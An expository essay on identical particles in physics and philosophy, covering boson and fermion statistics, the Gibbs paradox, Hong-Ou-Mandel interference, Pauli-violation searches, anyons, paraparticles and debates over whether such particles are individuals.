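The four classical arrangements correspond to four independent quantum states: L(1)L(2), R(1)R(2), L(1)R(2) and R(1)L(2). The last two can combine into Ψ₊ and Ψ₋. Exchanging the particles leaves L(1)L(2), R(1)R(2) and Ψ₊ unchanged, and bosons can occupy any of these three states. The exchange reverses the sign of Ψ₋, which is the only state fermions can occupy.

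The Pauli exclusion principle follows in one line. Suppose that two fermions are both in some state a. Their joint state would have to be

[a(1)a(2) − a(1)a(2)] / √2 = 0,

so its amplitude is zero and the arrangement never occurs. No force pushes the fermions apart; there is simply no such state for them to have. The two electrons in a helium atom can both occupy the lowest level because their spins are opposite, which makes their states different. Lithium has a third electron, which must go to a higher level, and this is why lithium is a reactive metal and helium is an inert gas. Wolfgang Pauli originally inferred the principle from the light that atoms emit. In 1926 Dirac and Werner Heisenberg showed that symmetric and antisymmetric states account for both the boson and the fermion counts.

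Indistinguishability alone does not explain why there are only these two families. The common argument that it does starts from the premise that an exchange makes no observable difference, so it can only multiply the state by a number. A second exchange restores the original labels, so the square of that number is 1, and the number must be 1 or −1.

The first step of this argument assumes too much. The indistinguishability postulate requires only that no observation, at any time, could distinguish a permuted state from the original. Caulton and Butterfield (2010) explain in *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism* that physicists can satisfy it either by allowing only symmetric and antisymmetric states, or by allowing other states and denying that anyone can measure quantities that single out a particle, such as the position of particle 1. In the second case, the permuted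 state might be a different state that gives the same results.

With three particles in three different states, there are six ways to assign the labels, and so six independent joint states. One combination of the six is fully symmetric and one is fully antisymmetric. The remaining four dimensions contain states that some permutations turn into genuinely different ones. Particles in such states ("paraparticles") would satisfy the indistinguishability postulate without being bosons or fermions. No known fundamental particle is a paraparticle, but indistinguishability alone does not rule them out. Goyal's derivation of bosons and fermions needs a postulate about detection events and a further condition on isolated systems.

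### The Gibbs paradox

In the 1870s, the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs encountered a problem about exchanging like particles while studying mixtures of gases. It resembles the problem of indistinguishability, which physicists often present as a discovery of quantum theory.

Imagine a box with a partition in the middle. On the left is one mole of helium, about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and on the right is one mole of neon at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, each gas spreads through twice its former volume, and the entropy rises by

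ΔS = 2R ln 2 ≈ 2 × 8.314 × 0.693 ≈ 11.5 joules per kelvin,

where R is the gas constant. This increase represents a lost opportunity. An engineer could have made the gases do work as they mixed, by using two pistons that each let one gas through and block the other. At 300 kelvin they would have done about 3,500 joules of work.

If both sides contain helium, removing the partition does not raise the entropy, and sliding it back restores the original condition. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, stresses that this means restoring the original pressure, volume, energy and composition, not returning every atom to its old side.

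Gibbs found it striking that the entropy increase from mixing two different gases does not depend on how different they are. The entropy rises by 11.5 joules per kelvin however similar the gases are, but it does not rise at all if they are identical.

A second difficulty arises when we calculate the entropy from the behavior of atoms. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic states that fit what we can measure. Versteegh and Dieks (2010), in *The Gibbs paradox and the distinguishability of identical particles*, consider N atoms on each side, each with X available states while the partition is in place. Removing the partition gives every atom 2X states, so W goes from X²ᴺ to (2X)²ᴺ. The entropy therefore rises by 2Nk ln 2, or 11.5 joules per kelvin for a mole on each side. This is right for helium and neon. But the calculation doesn't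 depend on what the gases are, so it wrongly gives the same increase when both sides contain helium.

The traditional remedy is to divide W by N! for every group of N like atoms that share a space, because there are N! ways to permute their labels. With helium on both sides, W is then

X²ᴺ / (N!)² before, and (2X)²ᴺ / (2N)! after.

W now increases by a factor close to √(πN), instead of 2²ᴺ. For ten atoms on each side, the factor is less than six instead of more than a million. For a mole on each side, the entropy rises by only 4 × 10⁻²² joules per kelvin, far too little to measure. This rise occurs because the open box allows slightly unequal numbers of atoms in the two halves. If the gases are helium and neon, each has the same factor of N! before and after, so the factors cancel and the entropy still rises by the full 11.5 joules per kelvin.

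### Where the N! comes from

Physicists agree that dividing by N! works, but they disagree about why. Erwin Schrödinger credited quantum theory, writing in 1946 that "exchange between like particles is not a real event" (quoted in Saunders, *The Gibbs Paradox*, 2018). He thought that when helium mixes with helium, there is no real diffusion and so no entropy to account for. On this view, classical physics could not justify the division, because a classical particle's continuous path distinguishes it from every other particle. Many physicists still accept the quantum explanation. *Statistical mechanics from quantum envariance and exchange symmetry* (2025), for instance, gives it as the resolution of the Gibbs paradox.

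There are good reasons to doubt it. Versteegh and Dieks point out that, if it were correct, a thought experiment about classical gases would prove that the world is quantum mechanical, which is hard to believe. Saunders objects that atoms which start on the left do spread to the right, in both quantum and classical physics. Colloids, such as the droplets in milk, are another problem. A droplet contains an enormous number of molecules and no two droplets are exactly alike, yet physicists need the N! for them too. *Testing the Foundations of Classical Entropy* (2015) calls it a fallacy to believe that the factor has no classical explanation, and notes that Gibbs derived it before quantum mechanics existed.

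Quantum theory does help with the sudden drop from 11.5 to zero. It explains why no series of small steps leads from helium to neon, and how particles can be exactly alike, since all electrons are excitations of a single field. But atoms of one kind can have internal states that differ by degrees. As these states go from identical to perfectly distinguishable, the quantum entropy of mixing rises smoothly from zero to its full amount, according to *Colloquium* (2026), a review of quantum information processing with identical particles. Dennis Dieks and others have questioned this solution because it assumes that the quantum measure of entropy is the same as thermodynamic entropy.

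Saunders agrees with Schrödinger that permuting like particles does not produce a new state, but he thinks this is also true in classical physics. Gibbs proposed this in 1902, when he treated all arrangements that differ only by a permutation as a single "generic phase". Gibbs's main argument was that this gives the right entropy, which few people found sufficient. The usual objection is that classical particles can be told apart by their paths. Saunders replies that quantum particles sometimes have paths too. Two heavy, well-separated bosons in a symmetric state can follow different, nearly definite paths, but they are still indistinguishable in the sense that matters for counting, and there is no further fact about which particle is on which path.

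The physicist Abraham Pais described a case that seems to show the opposite. He shows someone two identical balls on a table, asks them to close their eyes, and perhaps switches the balls. They can't tell whether he did, but Pais knows. Versteegh and Dieks likewise hold that a physical switch produces a different microscopic state, because the particles then have different histories. Saunders accepts that the switch is a real process, but says it ends in the same state it began in, like a walk around the block. His answer seems better, because a state describes a single time, and nothing about the balls afterwards, including how they will move, depends on whether Pais switched them.

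Nico van Kampen and Dieks keep the labels and find the N! elsewhere. Suppose the N atoms in a box come from a much larger stock of M atoms. The number of ways to choose which N are in the box is

M! / [N! (M − N)!] ≈ Mᴺ / N!.

The N! now appears because the atoms are distinguishable, so it matters which of them are in the box. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) uses a similar idea for the partition. If both sides contain helium, we do not know which N of the 2N atoms are on the left, so the count before mixing should include every choice. This multiplies the earlier count by (2N)!/(N!)², and removing the partition then multiplies W by only √(πN), just as it does when one divides by factorials. If the gases are helium and neon, we know which atoms are on the left, so there is only one choice to count.

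Versteegh and Dieks take a more radical view. They accept that the statistical entropy rises by 2Nk ln 2 when helium mixes with helium, because every atom can reach twice as many states. Thermodynamics does not distinguish individual atoms, so its entropy is a different quantity and need not rise. They also answer the objection that, without dividing by N!, all the gas in two connected containers should move into the larger one. If one keeps the atoms labelled throughout and counts the ways to choose which atoms are in each container, the most probable outcome is equal density, as experiments find.

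Jaynes considers Schrödinger's question about real events irrelevant. He imagines two kinds of argon that are alike except that only one dissolves in whifnium, an undiscovered element. Today's chemists would say that mixing them does not increase the entropy, and all their measurements would agree. A future chemist with some whifnium could separate the two kinds and use their mixing to do work, and would say that mixing increases the entropy by 2R ln 2. Both are right, even though the atoms follow the same paths, because entropy depends on which large-scale quantities the chemist chooses to control. Jaynes remarks that the discovery of isotopes came close to being a real example. He adds that no theory can determine how entropy depends on the number of particles until it describes a process in which that number changes.

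*Permutations, redux* (Caulton 2023) points out that van Kampen's approach derives the entropy of a sealed box of gas from all the molecules of that kind in the universe, although the ones outside cannot mix with those inside. Saunders adds that the approach requires particles whose total number never changes, which nuclear reactions rule out even for atoms. These are reasons to find the unlabelled description more natural, but they don't refute the labelled one. Caulton shows that the two classical theories give the same equilibrium statistics, and that both can give an entropy that doubles when the amount of gas doubles. The Gibbs paradox therefore doesn't show whether particles have identity.

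### From counting to identity

If classical particles can be indistinguishable too, something other than indistinguishability must explain why two bosons in two boxes behave differently from two tossed coins. Saunders attributes the difference to how classical and quantum mechanics measure the size of a set of states.

Two classical coins have the same odds whether or not they are labeled. Their possible states can be represented by a square, with one coin's state on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Dividing each side into heads and tails gives four equal quarters. Ignoring which coin is which amounts to folding the square along the diagonal that runs through the two-heads and two-tails quarters. The two mixed quarters then coincide and form one full quarter, while the two-heads and two-tails quarters are each folded in half. Their areas are in the ratio 1 : ½ : ½, so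 the chance of one head and one tail is still 1/2.

Quantum states are discrete, so they have no area to fold in half. Two bosons have three independent joint states, and each counts as one, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. If we divide the coins' square into a much finer grid, the half-cells along the diagonal make up a tiny share of it, and it hardly matters whether they count as halves or as ones. This is why the classical and quantum counts agree for a dilute gas. The new statistics require both permutation symmetry and the discreteness of quantum states.

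This undermines the classical half of the argument from counting. A chance of 1/2 does not show that classical particles have an identity beyond their properties, because a theory without such identities also predicts it. The philosopher Nick Huggett likewise argues that no experiment favors either the labelled or the unlabelled description of a classical gas.

Steven French, another philosopher of physics, has challenged the quantum half. Suppose that bosons are individuals and that their labels refer to them. The laws treat all bosons of one kind alike, so a pair that starts in a symmetric state stays in one. Such a pair can be in L(1)L(2), R(1)R(2) or Ψ₊, but never in Ψ₋. It can therefore never be in L(1)R(2) alone, because that state is a combination of Ψ₊ and Ψ₋. Three states are available, and the probabilities of 1/3 follow even though each boson has an identity. Caulton and Butterfield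 similarly argue that the argument from counting goes wrong by treating L(1)R(2) and R(1)L(2) as two descriptions of one state that bosons can have, when bosons can have neither.

Removing French's labels would not change any prediction, so one can still object that they are unnecessary. But this is an argument from economy, and it also applies to the labels on classical particles of a single kind.

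## What experiments show about hidden differences between particles

No experiment could detect labels like French's. But if every particle carried a tag as part of its physical state, like a serial number too small for any microscope, the tags would record which particle went where and so prevent interference. Physicists can therefore test for such tags by checking whether the particles interfere, even without knowing how to read the tags.

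### Two photons at a beam splitter

A beam splitter is a partly silvered mirror that transmits half the light that hits it and reflects the rest. For a single photon, the amplitude is 1/√2 for transmission and i/√2 for reflection. The factor i, the square root of −1, rotates the amplitude's arrow by a quarter turn. Energy conservation requires a rotation of this kind.

If two photons arrive from opposite sides of a 50/50 beam splitter, they can end up at different exits in two ways. Both may go through, with amplitude (1/√2)(1/√2) = 1/2, or both may bounce, with amplitude (i/√2)(i/√2) = −1/2. If hidden tags distinguished the photons, the two cases would differ in which photon is at which exit, so their probabilities would add to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Without tags, the final state is the same in both cases, so the amplitudes combine before being squared to give a probability. For bosons, which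 include photons, the amplitudes add to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. For fermions, one amplitude is subtracted from the other, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

| Particles | One at each exit | Both at the same exit |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Identical bosons | 0 | 1 |
| Identical fermions | 1 | 0 |

Chung Ki Hong, Zhe Yu Ou and Leonard Mandel reported the experiment in *Measurement of subpicosecond time intervals between two photons by interference* (1987). As the title suggests, they wanted to time photons more finely than detectors could. They shone a laser into a crystal in which a photon occasionally splits into two of lower energy, and steered the two photons to opposite sides of a beam splitter. Then they varied the difference between the two path lengths and counted how often the detectors at both exits fired together. When one photon arrived well before the other, these coincidences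 occurred at the normal rate. When the photons arrived together, the rate dropped almost to zero. The dip was only about 50 femtoseconds wide (the time light takes to travel 0.015 millimeters), according to the review *Hanburry Brown and Twiss, Hong Ou and Mandel effects* (2020).

If every photon had its own tag, there would be no dip. Even a few hidden kinds would make it shallower. With K equally common kinds, two random photons would match with probability 1/K, and the chance of a coincidence would be ½(1 − 1/K). For two kinds this is 1/4, so the rate would fall only to half its normal value. Other experiments show that particles from independent sources also interfere, which wouldn't be explained even if photons from the same split always shared a tag.

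Lopes, Imanaliev and colleagues (2015), in *An atomic Hong-Ou-Mandel experiment*, repeated the test with helium atoms. They cooled 50,000 to 60,000 atoms into a single quantum state and used laser light to knock out pairs. More laser pulses served as mirror and beam splitter, and a detector 45 centimeters below recorded where and when each atom landed. Coincidences fell by 65 percent, give or take 7 points. The dip was incomplete because the beams sometimes contained more than one atom. Neither ordinary waves nor atoms of two equally common hidden kinds could have produced a dip of more than 50 percent. The result is only two standard deviations beyond that limit, so it is weaker evidence than the photon experiments, but it comes from whole atoms made of electrons, protons and neutrons. Quensen, Hetzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hong-Ou-Mandel interference of more than 10 indistinguishable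 atoms*, have since extended the effect to larger groups.

### Making the photons different by degrees

Experimenters can also add a tag on purpose. Bouchard, Sit and colleagues (2020), in *Two-photon interference*, give the chance of a coincidence for photons that are partly alike:

P = (1 − |s|²) / 2,

where s is the overlap of their states, 1 if the states are the same and 0 if a measurement could tell them apart with certainty. If the photons differ only in their direction of polarization, by an angle θ, then s = cos θ. Parallel photons never leave by different exits. At 30 degrees they do so in 1/8 of cases, at 45 degrees in 1/4, and at 90 degrees in 1/2, as if they were tossed coins.

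A difference in arrival time works in the same way. If the photons' frequencies follow a bell curve of width σ and one photon is late by a time τ, the chance is

P = ½ − ½ exp(−σ²τ²),

as Agata Brańczyk's notes on the effect (2013) derive. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1/2 as the delay grows. So whether two photons behave as indistinguishable is a matter of degree, though whether they are both photons is not.

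A tag also has to survive until detection to prevent interference. *Quantum Nonlocality in Two-Photon Experiments at Berkeley* describes an apparatus in which a "labeler" rotates one photon's polarization, which removes the dip. The "erasers" are polarizers in front of the detectors. When they are set at 45 degrees to both polarizations, they let through only photons whose polarization no longer shows which was which, and the dip returns.

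The kind of particle that went in cannot be identified from the exits alone. Bouchard and colleagues explain that two photons always leave by different exits, like fermions, if their polarizations form an antisymmetric joint state. The path part of their state must then be antisymmetric too, because the photons are still bosons and their complete state must be symmetric. Neither photon has a polarization of its own that could serve as a tag.

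### Colliding nuclei

A collision between two nuclei resembles a beam splitter. Suppose two nuclei of the same kind approach each other head-on at equal speeds, and detectors wait on either side at 90 degrees to their line of flight. The nucleus from the left can go to the upper detector and the other to the lower, or the reverse. By symmetry, both possibilities have the same amplitude f. The probability is therefore

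- |f|² + |f|² = 2|f|² for distinguishable nuclei;
- |f + f|² = 4|f|² for identical bosons;
- |f − f|² = 0 for identical fermions with the same spin.

Nevill Mott predicted the doubling for bosons in 1930, and James Chadwick confirmed it the same year by firing alpha particles (helium nuclei) into helium gas. Carbon-12 nuclei show the same doubling when they scatter off one another, but not when they scatter off carbon-13, which has one more neutron. The forces between the nuclei are nearly the same in both cases.

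A hidden tag would change the scattering rate in the same way spin does. Protons have two spin states, and in a random mixture only half of the pairs match, so the rate at 90 degrees is |f|² instead of the zero expected if all the spins matched. For K equally common internal states, the rate is 2|f|²(1 ± 1/K), with the plus sign for bosons and the minus sign for fermions. If alpha particles came in two equally common hidden kinds, Chadwick would have found one and a half times the classical rate instead of twice that rate.

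### Searches for an electron that breaks the rule

The periodic table is strong evidence against hidden differences between electrons. If electrons came in two hidden kinds, the lowest level of an atom could hold four of them instead of two, and the first inert element would be beryllium instead of helium.

Physicists once discovered a hidden difference by this kind of reasoning. In the quark model of the 1960s, the omega-minus particle consists of three strange quarks with parallel spins, all in the same lowest state. Quarks are fermions, so the exclusion principle seemed to forbid this arrangement. In 1964 Oscar Greenberg proposed that quarks obey more general statistics. Physicists now accept an equivalent account, in which quarks come in three "colors" and the omega-minus contains one quark of each. Color also turned out to be the source of the strong force, so physicists could test for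 it in other ways.

Erik Ramberg and George Snow looked for much rarer violations in 1990. They passed a current through copper, bringing in electrons from outside. If one of these fell into the lowest level of an atom that already had two electrons there, it would emit an X-ray with slightly less energy than normal, about 7.7 instead of 8.0 kiloelectronvolts, because the extra electron screens the nucleus. They found no excess of X-rays at the lower energy. *New limits on the Pauli forbidden transitions in 12C nuclei* (2026) lists the resulting limit on β²/2, the probability that a new electron joins an atom in a forbidden state, along with later limits.

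The VIP experiment and its successor, VIP-2, use the same method in the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy. Since May 2019, VIP-2 has alternated periods with and without current, using the periods without current to measure the background.

| Experiment | Upper limit on β²/2 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ramberg and Snow | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁶ | Electrons in the current are new to the atoms |
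| VIP | 4.7 × 10⁻²⁹ | The same |
| VIP-2 | 8.5 × 10⁻³¹ | The same, with one test per scattering |
| VIP-2 | 2.47 × 10⁻⁴³ | The same, with far more frequent tests |
| Germanium | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | Electrons already in an atom can break the rule |

The two VIP-2 limits differ by a factor of more than a trillion because they rest on different estimates of how often an electron meets an atom. The cautious estimate divides the length of the copper by the average distance between scatterings. The other uses a model that *Nuclear Physics Mid Term Plan at LNGS* (2025) calls more realistic, in which an electron diffuses through the metal and meets an atom every 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds.

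The requirement for new electrons comes from a theorem by Albert Messiah and Greenberg, which generalizes French's point that a symmetric pair stays symmetric. An atom's own electrons would therefore never start to violate the exclusion principle. *Search for Pauli Exclusion Principle Violations with Gator at LNGS* (2024) points out that experiments on such electrons, like the germanium one, cannot test theories that obey this rule, though they constrain some models of quantum gravity. If all electrons in the universe already share one antisymmetric state, however, no electron is new to a copper atom, and none of these searches could find a violation.

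### Which tags remain possible

The experiments exclude unreadable tags as well as readable ones. In quantum theory, a difference in any part of two particles' states prevents perfect cancellation at the beam splitter, even if no instrument ever measures that part. A tag would therefore make the dip shallower even if it exerted no force and did not change the particle's mass.

But the experiments cannot exclude a tag that lies outside the quantum state and affects nothing. Bohmian particles, for example, have identities that make no difference to any prediction, and a haecceity would make none either, so the dip would be equally deep with or without such tags. The experiments therefore give a strong reason to think that no physical process depends on which electron is which, but they don't directly support denying that there is a fact about which is which.

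### When an exchange is a real event

Swapping the labels in a description changes only the notation, whereas carrying one particle around another is a process that takes time and could leave a trace.

If a particle in three dimensions travels once around another of its kind and returns to its starting point, its path can be lifted over the other particle and shrunk to a point, so the trip should have the same effect as staying put. A full circuit is equivalent to two exchanges in the same direction, so the number by which one exchange multiplies the state must square to 1, which again makes it 1 or −1.

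In a flat system, one particle's loop around another can't be lifted out of the plane, so an exchange can turn the amplitude's arrow by any angle θ. This is why Frank Wilczek called such particles anyons. Wang and Hazzard (2026) explain in *On R-parastatistics I* that a clockwise exchange undoes a counterclockwise one, so the two turn the arrow in opposite directions. Moving one particle all the way around the other turns the arrow by 2θ.

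Anyons are collective excitations of many electrons, not elementary particles, and can occur in a very thin layer at low temperature in a strong magnetic field. In 2020 James Nakamura, Michael Manfra and colleagues at Purdue University sent excitations with a third of an electron's charge along two paths around a small region and let the paths interfere. When the number of excitations inside the region changed by one, the interference pattern jumped by about a third of a cycle, as theory predicts for a full circuit with θ = 60 degrees.

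Schrödinger's remark that an exchange of like particles "is not a real event" is therefore false as a general claim about physical exchanges. Even for electrons, the change of sign becomes measurable if the exchange happens in only one part of a superposition. The phase shows that a circuit took place, but nobody can use it to tell afterwards which of the two anyons moved.

### Paraparticles

Paraparticles, which would be neither bosons nor fermions, could exist in any number of dimensions. Herbert Green proposed a theory of them in 1953, but later work showed that, under certain assumptions, such theories make the same predictions as theories of ordinary bosons and fermions with an additional property like color. Wang and Hazzard found a kind of paraparticle for which the predictions differ, in *Particle exchange statistics beyond fermions and bosons* (2023; published in *Nature* in January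 2025).

These paraparticles share hidden internal states that no local measurement can detect. Exchanging two particles applies a matrix R to these states instead of multiplying the whole state by a number. Exchanging the same two particles twice must still restore the original state, so R² = 1, and the two ways of reversing the order of three particles by swapping neighbors must give the same result.

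In one example, the hidden states are colors (unrelated to those of quarks), and no two particles can occupy the same level, whatever their colors. With two colors, a level has three options, because it can be empty or hold one red or one blue particle. For ordinary fermions with two spins, a level has four options, because one particle of each spin can share it. At very high temperature all options are equally likely, so the average number of particles in a level is 2/3 for the paraparticles and 1 for the fermions. Wang and Hazzard prove that no combination of free bosons and fermions reproduces the paraparticles' statistics.

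A month after the *Nature* paper, Mekonnen, Galley and Müller (2025), in *Invariance under quantum permutations rules out parastatistics*, gave two arguments that fundamental particles cannot behave this way if they are completely indistinguishable. The first uses the fact that a group of particles can be entangled with something else, so that measurements on the two are correlated. If the particles are completely indistinguishable, permuting them should leave these correlations unchanged, as well as every measurement on the particles alone. Mekonnen and colleagues prove that only bosons and fermions meet this condition.

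Their second argument uses a conditional exchange, which swaps two particles if they are close together and leaves them alone if they are far apart, when they are in a superposition of both. This doesn't affect bosons, or fermions if the change of sign is corrected. Paraparticles that were unaffected by every such operation could not be entangled with anything else or interact reversibly with it. These arguments fill a gap in the textbook derivation of bosons and fermions, but they require more than the indistinguishability postulate does. *Quantum Statistics Forbids Particle Exchange Statistics beyond Bosons and Fermions in 3D* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the rules for counting states.

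Markus Müller told Quanta Magazine (2025) that there is "absolutely no contradiction" between his group's result and Wang and Hazzard's. The new paraparticles are not indistinguishable in his sense. Two observers in different places can detect an exchange by comparing their measurements, though no single observer can. In their 2026 paper, Wang and Hazzard distinguish local indistinguishability, which their particles have, from absolute indistinguishability, which they lack. They add that physicists do not normally treat particle exchange as a fundamental symmetry like the others. Mekonnen and colleagues do not exclude paraparticles that arise from the collective behavior of other particles. Whether elementary paraparticles could exist is still an open question. Wang and Hazzard have promised a relativistic theory of them in a second paper.

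In *Analog quantum simulation of paraparticle statistics* (November 2026), Kim, Barrett and colleagues emulated two-color paraparticles on a chip with 16 superconducting qubits, which are two-state circuits. Each pair of qubits represented one place, and exciting the first or second qubit represented a red or blue particle there. Exchanging two particles shifted the phase of their quantum state by 180 degrees, to within 1 percent. At a simulated beam splitter, the particles left by different exits whether or not their colors matched, whereas ordinary fermions with different spins would do so only half of the time. The colors cannot be used to tell the particles apart because they belong to the state as a whole rather than to either particle.

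The exchange can be described in two ways. In terms of paraparticles, a red one and a blue one start at opposite ends of a row of three places, pass freely through each other and swap ends. In terms of qubits, the two excitations meet in the middle, where a strong interaction keeps them from sharing a place, and each returns to its starting end. Kim and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent, and both predict the same measurement results.

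## Whether indistinguishable particles are individuals

By about 1950, Erwin Schrödinger believed physics had shown that indistinguishable particles are not individuals. The ultimate constituents of matter "have no 'sameness' at all", he wrote, in a passage that de Ronde and Klarreich quote in *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality* (2025). He meant that it never makes sense to ask whether one electron is the same as another, not that electrons are hard to tell apart. Hermann Weyl's remark about the electron's missing alibi makes the same point about a single moment: if two boxes hold one electron each, there is no fact about which electron is in which box.

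An individual is a thing for which questions about its identity always make sense. Individuality at one time is separate from persistence, since an electron might be an individual at noon on Monday even if it does not last until Tuesday.

### Non-individuals and quasi-sets

In 2006 the philosophers Steven French and Décio Krause gave the name "received view" to the position that classical particles are individuals and quantum particles are not. Its main support is the two-box count, in which exchanging two particles produces no new arrangement. "The same as" doesn't apply to a non-individual, much as "heavier than" doesn't apply to days of the week. This doesn't mean that a non-individual differs from itself, which would be a contradiction.

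Ordinary mathematics treats every object as an individual. If a is a member of a set, then the set {a} also exists, and only a has the property of belonging to it. Anyone who puts two electrons into a set has therefore already treated them as individuals.

Krause's quasi-set theory, as Dieks (2021) explains in *Identical Particles in Quantum Mechanics*, has two kinds of basic element. M-atoms stand for everyday objects and obey the usual logic. For m-atoms, which stand for quantum particles, the theory's grammar does not allow the formula x = y, so it is neither true nor false. The theory instead uses a weaker relation, x ≡ y, which means that x and y are indistinguishable. A collection of m-atoms has a "quasi-cardinal", the number of its members, but the members cannot be ordered or named. The electrons in a helium atom form a quasi-set with quasi-cardinal 2, although neither is the first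 or the second. By a theorem of the theory, replacing a member with an indistinguishable one from elsewhere gives a collection indistinguishable from the original.

Graciela Domenech, Federico Holik and Krause rebuilt the quantum mechanics of many particles on this basis in 2008. Their basic states specify only how many particles are in each energy level, for instance four in the lowest, two in the next and one in the fourth. The result has the same mathematical structure as the label-free formalism that physicists use in quantum field theory. Treating particles as non-individuals therefore changes no predictions, and the objections to it are philosophical.

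### Counting without identity

The main objection is that counting requires identity. If there are two electrons, a and b, then "a is b" is false and therefore meaningful, and so is its negation, "a is not b". Francesco Berto, whose version of the argument Dieks quotes, concludes that identity must apply to anything that comes in a definite number.

Krause and Jonas Arenhart reply that one can count things without going through them one by one. The electrons in a helium atom together have twice the charge of a single electron, so we can tell there are two without pointing to either. This shows how we could know the number, but Berto's argument is about what it means to say there are two. To answer him, a defender of non-individuals has to deny that "there are two electrons" means "there is an electron a, and a different electron b". Defenders can do this with quasi-set theory, which treats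 number as more basic than difference. That is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who understands "two" only as "one and another".

Dieks has a different worry, which is that a quantum state with an occupation number of three need not contain three things. He borrows an analogy from Schrödinger. If you pay a one-euro coin into a bank account that holds 100 euros, the balance becomes 101 euros, but none of them is the one you paid in. The account contains a sum of money, and nobody concludes that it contains 101 euros without identity or that describing it takes a new set theory.

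The history of how physicists came to count bosons gives this some support. In 1914 Paul Ehrenfest and Heike Kamerlingh Onnes considered three units of energy distributed over two oscillators. Independent particles could be distributed in 2³ = 8 ways, but Planck's formula gives four, because only the total energy of each oscillator matters. Ehrenfest and Kamerlingh Onnes warned readers not to mistake the units for particles. Ten years later, Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein applied the same formula to light quanta and gas atoms, using a method for counting amounts of energy to count objects. Dieks thinks the notion of a particle without identity arose from this mixing of amounts with objects.

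In a paper also titled *Identical particles in quantum mechanics* (2020), Krause replies that describing the euros in standard set theory gives them a kind of individuality. But Dieks doesn't need the euros to form a set, because he denies that the account contains several things. The analogy is weaker for electrons, which never share a state. Dieks accepts this, and notes that if every account could hold at most one euro, we could identify each euro by its account.

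### Two things exactly alike

Someone who insists that electrons are individuals faces a problem with Leibniz's principle that no two things share all their properties. Suppose there is one electron at the South Pole and one at the North Pole, with the same spin. If S and N are the states located at the two poles, the joint state is

Ψ = [S(1)N(2) − N(1)S(2)] / √2.

If 1 and 2 are names of electrons, electron 1 is at the South Pole in one term and at the North Pole in the other. Each term has an amplitude of size 1/√2, so each electron has a 1/2 chance of being found at the South Pole. French and Michael Redhead showed in 1988 that, in general, two bosons or two fermions have all the same properties, and each is related to the other in the same way. On this reading, two electrons do not differ even in location, as two coins from the same mint do. Either Leibniz's principle is false or it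 needs a broader notion of difference. If it is false, an electron's individuality has to come from a haecceity or something equally remote from physics.

Max Black's two iron spheres, which are exactly alike even in their relations, suggest a less demanding standard for discernibility. If they are two miles apart, each is two miles from a sphere, and no sphere is two miles from itself, so there must be at least two of them. Philosophers call things weakly discernible if they stand in a relation that nothing can bear to itself. This is a weaker difference than that between a red ball and a white one, which differ in a property, or between two moments, where "earlier than" holds in only one direction. The idea comes from W. V. Quine, and Simon Saunders applied it to physics in 2003.

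Saunders and Fred Muller argued in 2008 that electrons are like Black's spheres. Their standard example is a pair of electrons in the spin state

[↑(1)↓(2) − ↓(1)↑(2)] / √2.

Neither electron has a definite spin of its own, since a measurement on either gives up or down with equal probability. But their total spin is zero, so measuring both along the same direction always gives opposite results. The electrons therefore seem to have opposite spins, and no electron has a spin opposite to its own. If so, this relation distinguishes them within quantum theory, without any haecceity.

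Muller and Michael Seevinck extended the argument to bosons in *Discerning elementary particles* (2009). They used the fact that a particle's position and momentum operators do not commute, meaning that the order in which one applies them matters. One particle's position operator does commute with another's momentum operator, so each particle has a relation to the others that it does not have to itself.

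Several critics, including French, Krause and Katherine Hawley, find the reasoning circular, because a relation between two things can hold only if there are already two things. This objection would count against Black's spheres too. *Identical Quantum Particles and Weak Discernibility* (Dieks and Versteegh 2007) accepts the argument for the spheres but rejects it for electrons. Its example is a bank account with five euros, each of which must go to a different account when the money is transferred. The euros then stand in the relation "can only go to a different account from", which no euro bears to itself. By Saunders and Muller's reasoning, the account would contain five distinct objects. But the relation concerns what would happen after a transfer, so it does not show that the euros are distinct while they are still in the account. "Opposite spins" likewise describes the results of measurements,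 and standard quantum mechanics does not allow us to assume that the electrons had those spins beforehand.

Dieks and Versteegh also propose testing whether two things can be named separately by their relations to an outside object. If we add a third sphere to Black's universe, closer to one of the original two, we can name those two by their distances from it. We cannot name two electrons this way. Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 changes nothing measurable, so every quantum relation between an outside object and electron 1 also holds between that object and electron 2.

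A more technical objection is that Saunders and Muller chose the wrong quantities. In *Weak Discernibility For Quanta, The Right Way* (2013), Huggett and Norton argue that the quantities used for bosons are not symmetric under an exchange of labels, so they do not represent anything physical, and that those used for fermions have the same value in every state, so measuring them would reveal nothing. Norton also argues, in *Weak Discernibility and Relations Between Quanta* (2014), that the relation Saunders and Muller use is not a physical observable. Their argument seems repairable, since Huggett and Norton derive a similar conclusion from acceptable quantities, and Adam Caulton does so for bosons, fermions and paraparticles in *Discerning "indistinguishable" quantum systems* (2014).

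The repairs do not answer Dieks and Versteegh, because choosing a better observable still means choosing something to measure. Even a fully successful argument would establish only that there are two electrons, without identifying any way in which they differ. Defenders of non-individuals would still have to address it, though, because, as *Logical aspects of quantum (non-)individuality* (2008) points out, things distinguished only by a relation would still be individuals.

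### What the labels name

All of this assumes that the labels 1 and 2 name electrons. Caulton calls this assumption "factorism", after the separate mathematical spaces, or factors, that the labels mark. Dieks, Andrea Lubberdink, Caulton and Tomasz Bigaj reject it. The assumption is harmless in classical mechanics, because each label goes with one particle's position and motion. In quantum mechanics, antisymmetry is required across every electron in the universe. Dieks and Lubberdink (2019) observe in *Identical quantum particles as distinguishable objects* that if labels named electrons, each electron would be equally present wherever there are any. No electron would then be in your body rather than elsewhere.

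They propose identifying the electrons by the states S and N rather than by the numbers. The same formula Ψ then describes a very different situation.

| Question about Ψ | If 1 and 2 name the electrons | If S and N pick out the electrons |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the electrons? | Each is equally at both poles | One is at the South Pole, one at the North Pole |
| Do they differ in any property? | No | Yes, in location |
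| What do 1 and 2 stand for? | Particles | Places in the formula |

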